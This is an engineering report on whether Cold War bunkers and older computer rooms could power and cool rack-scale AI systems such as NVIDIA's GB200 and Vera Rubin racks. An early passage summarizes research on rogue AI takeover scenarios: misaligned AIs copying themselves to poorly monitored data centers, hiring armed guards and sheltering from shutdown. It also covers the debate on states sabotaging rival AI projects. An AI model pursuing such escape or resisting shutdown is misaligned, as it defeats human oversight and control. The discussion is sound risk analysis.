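# Power, cooling and floor loading of rack-scale AI systems compared with older hardened computer sites

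## How a computer room and a hardened site work

A data center is a building full of computers mounted in racks, which are steel cabinets about the size of a wardrobe. In the newest AI systems, one computer fills a whole rack. NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 is one such *rack-scale system*. It has 72 processors (GPUs) wired to act as one machine and draws more than 100 kilowatts of electricity. Cold War engineers put their computers in bunkers under soil or rock, or in locked and guarded rooms inside ordinary buildings. Whether one of these older sites can run a rack-scale system depends on whether it can supply enough power, support the rack's weight, fit the rack through its doors and, above all, remove the heat.

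In March 2026 Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. In October Ukrainian drones took out three belonging to the Russian internet company Yandex. Connor Martin, who recounts both attacks in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* (2026), puts the vulnerability down to the size of data centers, their fixed locations and the way their systems hang together. Some governments are now looking underground. Emirati officials are considering burying part of a 5-gigawatt AI project and putting the most sensitive facilities inside mountains, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), and Russia may move data centers underground too, as Cawley (2026), in *Russia wants to camouflage its data centers to stop them being bombed*,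 reported. An old bunker has one obvious attraction, which is that it already exists. Larry Hall, who owns a bunker company in Kansas, told Jones (2026), for *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*, that a new nuclear-hardened data center costs more than $2,000 per square foot in the US, twice the price of building above ground, and takes over three years. The cheapest site Hall's firm had priced was an existing bunker of 54,000 square feet for $45 million, or about $830 per square foot. (Hall is in the business of selling bunkers, and the estimate for a new shelter leaves out energy, cooling and servers, which is where most of the difficulty lies.)

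Researchers discuss hardening data centers as part of a debate about sabotage between states. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, without interfering. The interference could range from spoiling a training run to wrecking the hardware, and they think fear of it would hold everyone back. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). MAIM depends on data centers staying vulnerable, so burying them could weaken it. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja explain that the framework advises states not to harden AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, answer that a determined military project could use hardened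 underground data centers, which might both survive a strike and hide the work from rivals. They add that a country could harden its sites deliberately to make an attacker doubt that an attack was worth trying. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by one of three RAND researchers who had criticized MAIM earlier, argues that the threat itself is not credible. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier data centers are too large and give off too much heat to go underground easily. They say a state that hardened them anyway would divert money from research and confirm its rivals' suspicions. Researchers also dispute how much strikes would achieve even against unprotected sites. The model in *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* yields a delay of roughly one to five years, because the defender can replace lost machines and pool the surviving ones.

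Other writers worry about a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, running on hardware that people cannot reach to switch off. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) raises the possibility that rogue AIs could copy themselves to poorly monitored data centers and hire humans as armed guards for their hardware. In *Can we just pull the plug?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the refuge is a data center in a rogue state. In Holden Karnofsky's 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, as summarized in *Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario*, huge numbers of human-level AIs gather their resources in physical sites safe from human interference. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) at RAND ran four exercises in which a simulated National Security Council had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The scenarios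 are fairly vague about the refuge. A military bunker is one candidate, and its usefulness depends on whether, and for how long, the machines could run there after someone outside cut the power.

### From the chip to the outside air

Nearly all the electrical energy a computer uses becomes heat. Resistance in its circuits produces most of this heat, and friction turns the motion of the air from its fans into heat as well. Only a tiny amount of energy leaves in another form, as signals on outgoing cables. The Department of the Army's *Designing Facilities to Resist Nuclear Weapon Effects* (1983) makes this a design rule for bunkers, stating that all the electrical energy becomes waste heat inside the facility except what leaves in communication signals. For practical purposes, a rack therefore gives off as much heat as the power it draws.

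That number is measured in kilowatts (kW). One kilowatt is a thousand joules of energy per second. A portable electric heater on its high setting gives off about 1.5 kW, so a 100 kW rack gives off as much heat as about 67 heaters. In a bunker that is mainly a shelter, the occupants are the main source of heat. A person sitting still gives off roughly 100 watts, so the rack gives off as much heat as about a thousand people.

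Kilowatts measure how fast a rack produces heat, and kilowatt-hours measure the total. A 100 kW rack produces 2,400 kilowatt-hours of heat in a day. When outside air is available, the cooling system only has to keep up with the rate. In a closed bunker with a fixed store of cold water, the water must also be able to absorb the total.

Cooling engineers, particularly American ones, often measure cooling in *tons of refrigeration* instead. One ton is the rate of cooling that a short ton (2,000 pounds) of ice provides by melting over 24 hours. Melting a pound of ice absorbs about 144 British thermal units (BTU), so a short ton absorbs about 288,000 BTU in a day, or 12,000 BTU per hour, which is about 3.5 kW. A large window air conditioner provides about one ton of cooling, while the 100 kW rack needs about 28 tons.

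Heat passes from the chip into a metal plate. In an air-cooled computer, the plate has fins, and fans blow room air through them. With *direct liquid cooling*, liquid runs through the plate and carries the heat out of the rack in a pipe. Moving heat off the chips and out of the rack is called *heat capture*. The warm air then goes to air conditioners in or near the room. Warm liquid goes to a *coolant distribution unit* (CDU), a pump and heat exchanger that usually passes the heat to the building's own water loop, the *facility water*. The facility water runs to chillers, cooling towers or dry coolers (big radiators with fans), which release the heat outdoors. Removing heat from the site is called *heat rejection*. Capture and rejection can fail separately, so a rack with excellent liquid cooling still overheats if the building has nowhere to send the warm water.

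Each stream of air or water along this path gets warmer as it picks up heat, and engineers call the difference between its inlet and outlet the *temperature rise*. One equation connects it to everything else:

heat carried per second = mass of coolant per second × specific heat × temperature rise

Specific heat is the energy needed to warm one kilogram of the coolant by one degree. A hair dryer is a handy example: 1.5 kW going into about 30 liters of air per second gives a rise of roughly 40 °C. Halve the airflow and the rise doubles, which is why a dryer with a blocked intake cuts out. A computer room faces the same choice between moving more coolant and accepting a hotter outlet. (For anyone reading American manuals: a rise of 10 °C is a rise of 18 °F. The usual 32 degrees drop out, because this is a difference between two temperatures.)

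Heat flows unaided only from warmer things to cooler ones. If the outdoor air is hotter than the water that the computers need, a chiller has to move the heat outside, and the electricity that drives the chiller ends up as more heat. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Heating, Ventilating, and Air Conditioning of Hardened Installations* (2003), a reissue of a 1986 manual that the military has since cancelled, describes how this makes the design of a bunker circular. The cooling plant's fans, pumps and compressors help to determine the size of the power supply, which gives off heat and needs air itself, so the designer has to size the cooling again. A generator that turns 40 percent of its fuel's energy into electricity must burn 250 kW of fuel to supply a 100 kW rack, and the other 150 kW also has to leave the site, partly as hot exhaust.

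The surrounding rock absorbs heat from a warmer chamber, but it gives limited help with cooling because the flow declines as the nearest rock approaches the chamber's temperature.

### Secure rooms and hardened sites

People use "secure" both for computer rooms that protect information and for hardened sites built to withstand bombs. An ordinary secure computer room has controlled access and may have metal shielding in its walls to keep radio signals from leaking out. The facilities in RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) are a modern version. They run trained AI models and guard them against foreign governments with strict partitions between systems, links that pass data in one direction only, and mathematical checks on the design. None of these measures would stop a bomb. An ordinary secure room also typically takes its power, chilled water and air from the building around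 it, so it is limited by what the building can supply and is affected when the building's systems fail.

A *hardened site* has to keep working through weapon effects such as blast, ground shock and electromagnetic pulse (a burst of radio energy that can damage electronics). The Department of the Army lists other ways to survive besides hardening, including deception, duplication, dispersion and active defense. The Emirati plan would combine hardening with dispersion and active defense by spreading the campus over multiple locations and adding missile interceptors.

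American engineers measure floor strength in *pounds per square foot*, the weight each square foot can carry. Water one foot deep exerts about 62 pounds per square foot. For blast, they use pounds per square *inch* (psi), and one psi equals 144 pounds per square foot. *Overpressure* is how far the pressure in a blast wave rises above normal air pressure, and about 5 psi is enough to destroy most houses.

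The Army defines three levels of hardness. *Nominally hardened* facilities withstand tens of psi, *moderately hardened* ones hundreds, and *superhard* ones thousands or more. Openings that admit outside air for cooling can also admit a blast wave, so the harder the site, the stronger the case for closing it and storing its waste heat inside. The heat goes into a *heat sink*, a protected reservoir of water or ice. Nominally hardened sites can keep rejecting heat to the atmosphere after an attack, through protected air passages, but this becomes less and less feasible at higher levels of hardness.

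The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers distinguishes shallow-buried structures from deep-buried ones, which lie far enough down to withstand a burst directly overhead, typically several hundred or several thousand feet. The Corps considers deep sites almost invulnerable, but also the most expensive and troublesome to operate.

The 1983 manual covers only nuclear weapons, so an old psi rating is a poor guide to how a site would withstand a modern bomb designed to penetrate concrete. The rating also doesn't indicate how strong the computer room's floor is, since a bunker with thick walls can have a weak floor.

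### Operating modes

A hardened site usually runs much like any other building. Operators bring its special equipment into use in stages, as they cut one outside connection after another. The Corps describes the stages as follows.

| Mode | Air | Electricity | Cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Outside air, through chemical and biological filters | Usually the public grid | Ordinary cooling towers or radiators; heat sink full and cold, in reserve |
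| Alert | Filtered outside air; most other openings shut | The site's own plant, alone or sharing the load with the grid | Unhardened towers still running at shallow-buried sites; hardened equipment if attack is imminent |
| Attack | No outside air for the rooms; inside air recirculates through carbon filters | The site's own plant, on fuel from hardened tanks | Hardened heat sinks and hardened cooling towers |
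| Post-attack | As in alert, after the all-clear | As in alert | As in alert, using whatever outdoor equipment survived |

The heat sink has to be kept cold in peacetime because chilling it takes longer than most warnings last. A site that lets its reservoir warm up to save money has in effect given up much of its protection. The site also restricts movement in and out by stages. A few people may still pass in alert mode, but the doors stay shut during an attack. Communication is the exception, as the Corps requires even deep sites to have links that survive an attack.

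In attack mode the site is in *sealed operation*, with outside air, water and power cut off (the Army calls this period "seal-up"). The one large exception is the diesel engines, which need oxygen and still draw outside air through dust separators and scrubbers. *Endurance* is how long the site can operate this way, although the Corps also includes the post-attack period. When cooling water, fuel or oxygen runs out, the site enters a fifth mode, disaster, in which the installation no longer works and the remaining job is to keep people alive.

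A rack may run without trouble in a bunker for years of peacetime and still fail there on the first day of a war. In normal operation, the room must be able to cool so much power in one spot, and the site must be able to supply the total power and reject the total heat. When the site is sealed, it also matters how long it can keep doing this.

Whether the limit on running while closed up matters depends on the site's purpose. The Corps expects command and communication centers to keep working throughout an attack. Other facilities, such as underground factories, may stop work and close up during an attack, then restart after repairs. An AI system in a facility of the second kind could switch off its racks during the attack, which would eliminate nearly all of their heat. One that had to keep computing would need enough stored cooling for every hour the site was closed up.

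## Power density of current AI racks

The amount of cooling a closed bunker must store depends on the machine inside it. The GB300 NVL72, an update of the GB200 NVL72, has a *thermal design power* (TDP) of about 132 kW, so its cooling system must be able to remove that much heat for as long as the machine runs. Its successor, which began shipping in autumn 2026, has a TDP of up to about 240 kW. In most data centers, the typical rack draws less than 10 kW.

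### What fills the rack

The GB200 NVL72 is a stack of flat trays that slide into a cabinet like drawers. In the version from the server maker Supermicro, 18 of the trays do the computing. Each holds four GPUs and two general-purpose processors (CPUs), for a total of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. Nine switch trays in the middle of the stack pass data between the GPUs. Eight power shelves convert the building's alternating current to direct current at about 50 volts, and a *busbar*, a thick metal bar running up the back, carries it to the trays. Pipes called *manifolds* carry cool liquid to the trays and warm liquid away.

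Delivering 132 kW at only 50 volts takes 2,640 amperes. Lenovo specifies a busbar of only 1,400 amperes for its GB300 version, probably because it puts power shelves at both the top and the bottom of the rack, so that each half of the bar carries about half of the current.

NVIDIA's GB200 rack puts 72 GPUs in one cabinet so that short copper cables can connect them. A large AI model doesn't fit on one GPU, so its operators split it across many GPUs, which have to exchange intermediate results constantly. They do this over NVIDIA's NVLink connection, which moves 1.8 terabytes per second to and from each GPU. Four cartridges of copper cable at the back of the rack join every GPU to every switch tray. Copper links are cheap and use little power, but signals this fast fade within a meter or two, so everything they connect has to be close together. Optical fiber reaches much further, but it needs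 a converter at each end to turn electrical signals into light and back, which adds cost, heat and another part that can fail.

In Lenovo's rack, NVLink runs only within the cabinet, and traffic to other racks goes over a slower network. For the newer Vera Rubin NVL72, NVIDIA lists 216 terabytes per second between the GPUs inside the rack and 32.4 terabytes per second for the network leading out of it, a ratio of nearly seven to one.

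An operator therefore can't lower the heat density by moving half the trays across the room, because the trays would no longer work as one machine. Older servers were easy to spread across half-empty racks because each was a complete computer.

### Thermal design power, peak power and provisioned power

HPE, another server maker, publishes three power figures for the GB300 NVL72, and people often mix them up. The thermal design power is 132 kW. The electrical peak is about 155 kW. HPE also suggests that data centers build their busways, the enclosed conductors that bring electricity to the racks, to support 192 kW. (The labels don't help. HPE uses the same abbreviation, EDPp, for both the 155 and the 192.)

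The 132 kW figure applies to cooling. Power peaks occur because the GPUs in a training run tend to calculate together and then wait for data together, so the whole rack's power draw rises and falls sharply. A short peak has little effect on the cooling system. An extra 23 kW for one second is 23 kilojoules, enough to warm 10 kilograms of water by about half a degree Celsius. The electrical supply is much less able to absorb peaks, because it has to deliver current when the chips draw it. According to NVIDIA, the Vera Rubin rack has capacitors that store a little energy and smooth out the steepest swings.

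The 192 kW figure is a margin for sizing conductors, not an expected meter reading. An old site with 1,000 kW to spare for computers has enough power for seven racks at 132 kW each, but only five at 192 kW. Seven is the right number for heat. Whether the wiring can also feed seven depends on how it branches and how often the racks peak together.

The rack's eight power shelves of 33 kW each add up to 264 kW, but Supermicro lists their total as 132 kW because four of them are spares. The installed capacity of the shelves is therefore a poor guide to how much heat the rack produces.

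Lenovo lists a thermal design power of 135 kW for its GB300 rack and a peak of 155 kW, the same peak that HPE lists. Supermicro puts the operating power of the GB200 rack at 125 to 135 kW. These differences are too small to matter for an old building, and 132 kW is a reasonable working figure for either generation.

NVIDIA defines thermal design power as a planning level, not a forecast of what a rack will draw on a given day, and notes that racks seldom all need their maximum at once. Vera Rubin has two fixed settings. *MaxP* is the highest power setting for the GPUs and gives the rack a thermal design power of 227 kW. *MaxQ* caps the GPUs at a lower level, where they do the most work per watt. NVIDIA also sells software that moves unused power allowance between racks, and estimates that this could let a site fit up to 40 percent more GPUs into the same power supply. That figure is a best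 case from the company selling the GPUs, and reaching it requires a site built for cooling liquid at 45 °C.

NVIDIA's sizing advice is more useful for old buildings. The company recommends sizing the wiring and cooling near the rack for MaxP, but the facility water loop for MaxQ. Any one rack can then run at full power, but the loop doesn't need the capacity to cool all of them at full power at once.

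Published power figures for whole sites differ a lot because companies budget power differently. NVIDIA fits 40,000 Rubin GPUs, or about 556 racks, into a 100-megawatt site. That is 180 kW per rack, less than the rack's own maximum. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* allots 5 megawatts to 16 of the same racks, or about 310 kW each. NVIDIA's figure assumes the power-sharing software. Supermicro's looks more like conventional planning, with racks at full power plus storage, networking and cooling.

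### From eight GPUs to Kyber

| System | GPUs | Power | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air-cooled server, such as NVIDIA's DGX H100 | 8 | About 10 kW per server; 40 to 60 kW for a rack of them | Older generation, still in wide use |
| GB200 NVL72 | 72 | 125 to 135 kW per rack | In service |
| GB300 NVL72 | 72 | 132 to 135 kW per rack | In service and on sale |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | About 190 to 240 kW per rack | Shipping |
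| Kyber rack with Rubin Ultra GPUs | 144 | Up to about 600 kW per rack | Announced; date in dispute |

TechSpot gives a range of 40 to 60 kW for high-end GPU racks before the GB200, which corresponds to four to six servers per rack. A room that couldn't cool that much could take one server per rack. The newest generation still includes eight-GPU servers, but they produce more heat. *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell*, by the server maker 2CRSi, puts a liquid-cooled server with eight Rubin GPUs at about 24 kW. Nine of them fill a rack with 72 GPUs and draw about 216 kW, close to the power of a Vera Rubin NVL72, but the owner can install as few as one.

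Vendors' power figures vary more for Vera Rubin than for its predecessors. 2CRSi gives about 190 to more than 230 kW per rack, Supermicro sizes its cooling for NVIDIA's figure of 227 kW, and GIGABYTE's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* lists up to 240 kW. Some of the variation probably comes from the operating mode, and some may come from a late change to the chip. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance*, NVIDIA raised the power of each GPU from 1.8 to 2.3 kW. Across 72 GPUs, that adds 36 kW, almost the whole difference between 190 and 227 kW, so the lower figures may be older. Anyone sizing a room now would be safer using the higher figures.

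NVIDIA announced in November 2026 that Vera Rubin NVL72 racks had shipped, and Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reported that they were running at Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle Cloud.

Kyber, NVIDIA's next rack design, is meant for a GPU called Rubin Ultra. Jensen Huang, then NVIDIA's chief executive, confirmed the rack's 600 kW figure in a question session in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shows off Rubin Ultra with 600,000-Watt Kyber racks and infrastructure*. At that time the company planned to release Kyber in 2027, but in July 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis reported a delay to 2028. The delay arose because the midplane, a large circuit board inside the rack, was proving hard to manufacture, according to James (2026), in *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*. NVIDIA had also considered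 a stopgap that bolted two present-day racks together, but dropped it after cloud companies objected to its awkward layout and the work of running it, according to the SemiAnalysis account in The News International's *Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly delayed until 2028*.

NVIDIA denied the delay (Tu, 2026, *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact*). A week later Huang said the roadmap was intact but didn't address Kyber (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*). In November Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, called the roadmap "on track", again in general terms. The 600 kW figure is therefore a rough plan, since Huang gave it before the reported rise in power for the ordinary Rubin GPU. A 600 kW rack will also need a new kind of electrical supply, 800-volt direct current.

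The product names in this family can mislead anyone comparing specifications. Wong (2025), in *Taking the Data Center to the Next Level*, described Kyber as a rack for 576 GPUs, while heise online's *Kyber Rack* gives 144. Both figures are correct because each Rubin Ultra package contains four large chips, as Lockwood lists them, so 144 packages hold 576 chips. NVIDIA at first counted chips and later went back to counting packages, which is why it renamed the Vera Rubin NVL144 the Vera Rubin NVL72 without changing the number of packages. By 2026 "NVL576" meant a group of eight racks with optical links between them, so a planner who took it for a single rack would underestimate the floor space by a factor of eight.

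Buying from another company doesn't avoid the problem. AMD's Helios is also a rack-scale system, which HPE offers alongside the NVIDIA racks (*AI Rack-scale*). In *Vera Rubin*, Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) also count Amazon's Trainium 3 UltraServer and Google's TPU systems as rack-scale, and note that Google had rack-scale systems before the GB200.

### The average rack

The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers and surveys their operators every year, is the best independent source on ordinary racks. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) asked owners and operators for the most common rack power at their site. The 679 answers averaged just over 11 kW, up from 9 kW a year earlier. Most of the rise came from a small number of new sites with typical racks above 30 kW, and the average without them was 7.8 kW. The most frequent answer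 was 4 to 5 kW, as it has been for more than a decade.

Uptime Institute's *Data Center Capacity Growth Trends* (2026) reports that the typical rack draws less than 10 kW at 69 percent of surveyed sites and 50 kW or more at only 3 percent. Dense racks are spreading, though mostly as exceptions within a site. Thirteen percent of respondents now have at least one rack of 50 kW or more, up from 10 percent in 2025. The survey counts each site once, whatever its size, so a campus with thousands of AI racks weighs no more than a company's server room. The results are therefore a good guide to what a typical building has to cope with, but not to how much AI hardware exists.

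Other surveys report higher averages. Upsite Technologies' *What is Going on with Rack Density?* says that AFCOM, an association of data center professionals, found an average of 27 kW in 2026, up from 16 kW the year before. AFCOM probably surveyed a different mix of sites, and an average over racks can differ from an average over each site's most common rack. A GB300 rack draws about five times AFCOM's average and 12 times Uptime's. It also draws about 30 times as much as the 4 to 5 kW rack that is still the most common in Uptime's survey. More than a quarter of Uptime's respondents work in data centers over 15 years old, so many ordinary commercial buildings would probably struggle to support a GB300 rack as well.

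### Power per square meter and per computation

Room designers often express density as power per unit of floor area, which depends on whether the area includes the aisles. A GB200 rack covers about 0.64 square meters, so at 132 kW it draws roughly 200 kW per square meter of its own footprint. If each rack takes up 3 square meters including its share of the aisles (a reasonable round number), a room full of GB200 racks would draw 44 kW per square meter, compared with 1.7 kW per square meter for a room full of 5 kW racks at the same spacing.

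Real AI rooms fall below the first of these figures because they also hold racks other than the GPU racks. GIGABYTE's standard unit of eight Vera Rubin racks includes 12 more racks for management and other equipment. At 240 kW each, the eight Vera Rubin racks draw 1,920 kW. Spread over 20 positions of 3 square meters each, that is 32 kW per square meter, plus the power the other 12 racks use.

Floor averages can also mislead in the opposite direction. A single 132 kW GB200 rack in an otherwise empty room of 200 square meters gives an average of 0.66 kW per square meter, well under half the figure for the same room full of 5 kW racks. An old computer room with enough total cooling easily meets that average, but all the heat comes out of one cabinet, and equipment that spreads cooling evenly across the room delivers very little of it there.

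The third measure, energy per computation, has fallen while the others have risen. NVIDIA's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* cites SemiAnalysis benchmarks in which the GB300 NVL72 does up to 25 times as much work per watt as NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, when running the large language model DeepSeek V4 Pro. On another model, Kimi K2.6, the gain is up to 10 times. Rack power rose over the same step from 40 or 60 kW to 132 kW.

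NVIDIA expects something similar from Vera Rubin. In its comparison using the model Kimi K2 Thinking, the new rack produces up to 10 times as many tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) per megawatt as the GB200. The new rack also draws about 1.7 times as much power, so its output could be up to 17 times as high, with each token using as little as a tenth of the energy. The tenfold figure is a best case, since the advantage varies with how fast each user wants an answer, and NVIDIA chose the comparison.

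These gains come from smaller number formats and better software as well as from packing GPUs closely. For training, NVIDIA lists the Vera Rubin rack at 2,520 quadrillion operations per second with 4-bit numbers and 288 with 16-bit ones. With software improvements, NVIDIA saw performance per watt on DeepSeek V4 rise by up to five times in a single month. Older, less dense hardware would also get some of that improvement.

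The best machine for a hardened site can depend on the measure used. A bunker that can supply and cool 1,000 kW of computers in total could run seven GB200 racks (924 kW) or four Vera Rubin racks (908 kW). The heat is nearly the same, so a reservoir of cold water would last about equally long with the doors shut. In that time the four newer racks could produce up to ten times as many tokens. But each needs 227 kW of power and cooling. If the wiring and pipes can power and cool only 150 kW per rack, the bunker can't run the newer racks at full power, even if it has spare capacity elsewhere.

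## What older hardened and secure computer rooms were built to carry

Engineers sized the wiring and cooling of each older site for the computers of its day. Most of those computers consisted of cabinets that each gave off a few kilowatts into the room air, but some of the biggest machines drew as much power as several AI racks, and a few needed chilled water or refrigerant by the mid-1970s. AI racks differ mainly in how much heat they give off per square meter of floor. A GB300 NVL72 gives off 132 kW from about 0.64 square meters, far more per square meter than any Cold War computer.

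### The SAGE air-defense computers

From 1958 to 1983 the US Air Force tracked aircraft over North America with SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment. Each direction center had two IBM vacuum-tube computers, called AN/FSQ-7s, one running and the other on standby. Most of the centers were above-ground concrete blockhouses that could withstand about 5 psi, below the lowest of the Army's three levels of hardness.

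The computers used only about a third of the 3 megawatts usually quoted for the AN/FSQ-7. Computer Museum History Center's *Vigilance and Vacuum Tubes* (1998), a notice for a talk, gives 3,000,000 watts for each center, along with 49,000 vacuum tubes and a weight of 250 tons. O'Reilly's *Power supply*, a chapter of a book about the machine, says the pair of computers and all their associated equipment used about 1,000 kW, and lighting and air conditioning used the other 2,000 kW. Pete Karculias, who repaired the computers at McChord Air Force Base in the late 1960s, also gives a million watts for the computers in captions to his photographs, published by the museum SMECC.

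Sources differ on the floor area. MITRE, which led the design of the system, gives 7,500 square feet for each computer, or about 1,400 square meters for the pair. History of Information gives half an acre, about 2,000 square meters. Over those areas, 1,000 kW is 500 to 700 watts per square meter. The computer floor itself probably drew less per square meter, since the 1,000 kW seems to include more than 100 display consoles, many of them in other rooms. A room full of GB200 racks draws about 44,000 watts per square meter, 60 to 90 times the 500 to 700 watt estimate.

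A 1950s SAGE center, though, had enough electricity for a small AI cluster. Its 1,000 kW would run seven GB200 racks, which would need about 21 square meters of floor, including aisles. SAGE spread that power over an area larger than five tennis courts.

The equipment's heat was spread thinly, but it still needed a constant flow of cold air. Fans pushed chilled air in at the bottom of the cabinets and out at the top, and in cool weather the warm exhaust heated the building. If the air conditioning failed, a klaxon went off and the operator called the powerhouse. The crew had 60 seconds to restore cooling before they had to cut the power because, Karculias writes, the magnetic core memories would begin to melt. The klaxon went off once on his watch, but it was a false alarm.

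### Mainframes

From the 1960s to the 1980s, most large organizations, including military ones, used mainframes, big central computers made up of several cabinets. Manufacturers published site-planning manuals listing the heat, weight and airflow of every cabinet, so these figures are much better documented than SAGE's.

In most units of the System/360 family, blowers pulled room air in near the floor and pushed it out at the top. In its planning manual, IBM (1974) recommended a raised floor 12 inches high, which gave the owner somewhere to put the cables and could also serve as a duct for cold air. The company already worried about density. It warned that the heat came from a relatively small area and that owners should therefore take care over how they distributed the air. (The two largest models, the 85 and the 195, needed chilled water as well.)

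IBM wanted the room at 75 °F (24 °C), although the machines could take air at up to 90 °F (32 °C). If the air conditioning failed, this 15 °F margin gave repair crews some time, depending on the heat load. A room of 100 square meters with a 3-meter ceiling holds 300 cubic meters of air, which absorbs about 3,000 kilojoules in warming by 15 °F. A computer giving off 14 kW releases that much heat in three and a half minutes, though the air would take somewhat longer to warm in practice because the walls and furniture also absorb heat. A 132 kW rack releasing all its heat into the same air would warm it by 15 °F in 23 seconds.

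The IBM 3031 of the late 1970s gave off 37,400 to 47,900 BTU of heat per hour, or 11 to 14 kW, depending on the model, according to IBM's System/370 planning manual (1985). This heat came from three cabinets. In the largest model, one gave off about 9 kW, another about 5 kW, and the third only a quarter of a kilowatt. A few kilowatts per cabinet is therefore about right as an average, but a room designed for the 3031 had to handle 9 kW in one spot.

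The manual also gives an airflow of 3,490 cubic feet per minute (1.65 cubic meters per second) for the largest model. At that flow, the equation for heat carried by a coolant gives a temperature rise of about 7 °C, so the exhaust was barely warmer than the air on a hot summer day.

The IBM 3031's three cabinets covered about 3.9 square meters and gave off about 3.6 kW per square meter, compared with about 200 kW per square meter for a GB200 rack. The cabinets also needed space around them so technicians could open the doors and swing out the circuitry, and IBM's drawings call for 36 to 42 inches of clearance. With a meter of working space on every side, the 3031 took up about 23 square meters and gave off about 0.6 kW per square meter.

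The rest of a mainframe room often gave off less heat per square meter. The 2860 selector channel, one of the older units in the manual, passed data between the processor and equipment such as tape drives. It gave off at most 1.4 kW and occupied 14 square meters with its clearances, or 100 watts per square meter. Neighboring machines could share some of that space, which would raise the figure.

Owners could also spread this equipment out. The 3031's console could stand at the end of a 75-foot cable, and the control units for its disks and tapes could share up to 200 feet of cable. If one corner of the room got too hot, owners could usually move a cabinet elsewhere, an option the owner of an NVL72 doesn't have.

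The larger 3032 gave off up to 35 kW, two and a half times as much as the 3031. Chilled water carried away 20 kW of this, leaving 15 kW for the room air, almost exactly what the 3031 produced. The power and coolant unit beside it added up to 13 kW, again mostly to the water. If a building had chilled water, an air-conditioning system that could handle a 3031 could therefore nearly handle a 3032. Which of the two machines an old mainframe room held still matters when assessing it today, because a room with a 3032 once had water pipes under its floor.

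### The Cray-1

The Cray-1, a supercomputer from the mid-1970s, is the biggest exception to the usual picture. Cray Research's *CRAY-1 Computer Preliminary Site Planning* (1975) requires the customer to supply six three-phase circuits of 60 amperes at 208 volts. Together they could carry at most about 130 kW, nearly the same as the thermal design power of a GB300 rack. The real draw was presumably lower, since nobody plans to run every circuit at its limit.

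The machine was much wider than a rack. Its central column was 54 inches across, and the ring of power supplies around the base brought the total width to about 2.6 meters. If it had used all 130 kW, its power density would have been about 25 kW per square meter of its own footprint, an eighth of that of a GB200 rack. Air cooling would not have been enough even at this density. Pipes under the floor carried refrigerant from the computer to two condensing units, which transferred the heat to water.

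Supporting equipment also gave off heat. The Cray-1 ran on current at 400 hertz instead of the usual 60, so each installation had two motor-generators (electric motors driving generators) to convert the supply. Cray Research estimated that each released 90,000 BTU per hour, or about 26 kW, into its room. That is nearly twice as much heat as a whole 3031 produced.

A site that once ran a Cray-1 had the wiring, pipes and water supply to power and cool a load of nearly 130 kW in one place. If the pipes are still there, it would be a much better candidate for an AI rack than an ordinary mainframe room. But customers prepared these rooms specifically for the Cray-1, and few sites ever had one.

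### Server rooms of the 1990s and 2000s

By the 2000s many secure rooms held racks of standard servers. Guards, locks and radio shielding don't change how much heat a server gives off, so ordinary data centers are a reasonable guide to the heat load in these rooms. In Uptime Institute's surveys, racks of 4 to 5 kW have long been the most common, which works out to 1,300 to 1,700 watts per square meter, including aisles. Rooms from the 1990s were probably below this range.

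A secure server room from 2005 could thus be two or three times as dense as SAGE, and some of its racks may have been well above the average. IBM's mid-2000s planning guide for its POWER5 servers included instructions for a water-cooled heat exchanger that replaced a rack's rear door, which suggests that room air was not always enough to cool a rack.

| Equipment | Period | Power | Watts per square meter of room |
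|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE, pair of AN/FSQ-7 computers | 1958 to 1983 | About 1,000 kW | 500 to 700 |
| IBM 2860 selector channel | 1960s and 1970s | Up to 1.4 kW | 100 |
| IBM 3031 | Late 1970s and 1980s | 11 to 14 kW | 600 |
| IBM 3032 | Late 1970s and 1980s | Up to 35 kW | About 1,100, more than half of it to water |
| Cray-1 | From the mid-1970s | At most 130 kW | At most 8,000, nearly all to refrigerant |
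| Racks of standard servers | 2000s | 4 to 5 kW per rack | 1,300 to 1,700 |
| GB200 NVL72 | Current | 132 kW per rack | 44,000 |

All the densities are estimates. The 3032 figure assumes that the machine needed working space in the same proportion as the 3031. The Cray-1 figure includes a meter of space around the computer but leaves out its supporting equipment. Different assumptions could change a figure by a factor of two, but the gap between the last row and the others is much larger than that.

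### Cheyenne Mountain

Cheyenne Mountain, near Colorado Springs, is the best-known American bunker, and a surprising amount of information about its cooling is public. The military built it in the 1960s as the command center of NORAD, the joint US and Canadian organization that watches for air and missile attacks. Miners cut 4.5 acres of chambers and tunnels out of the granite, under about 2,000 feet of rock. The chambers hold 15 steel buildings mounted on springs. Twelve of them are three stories tall, according to C&E Museum's *Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado*.

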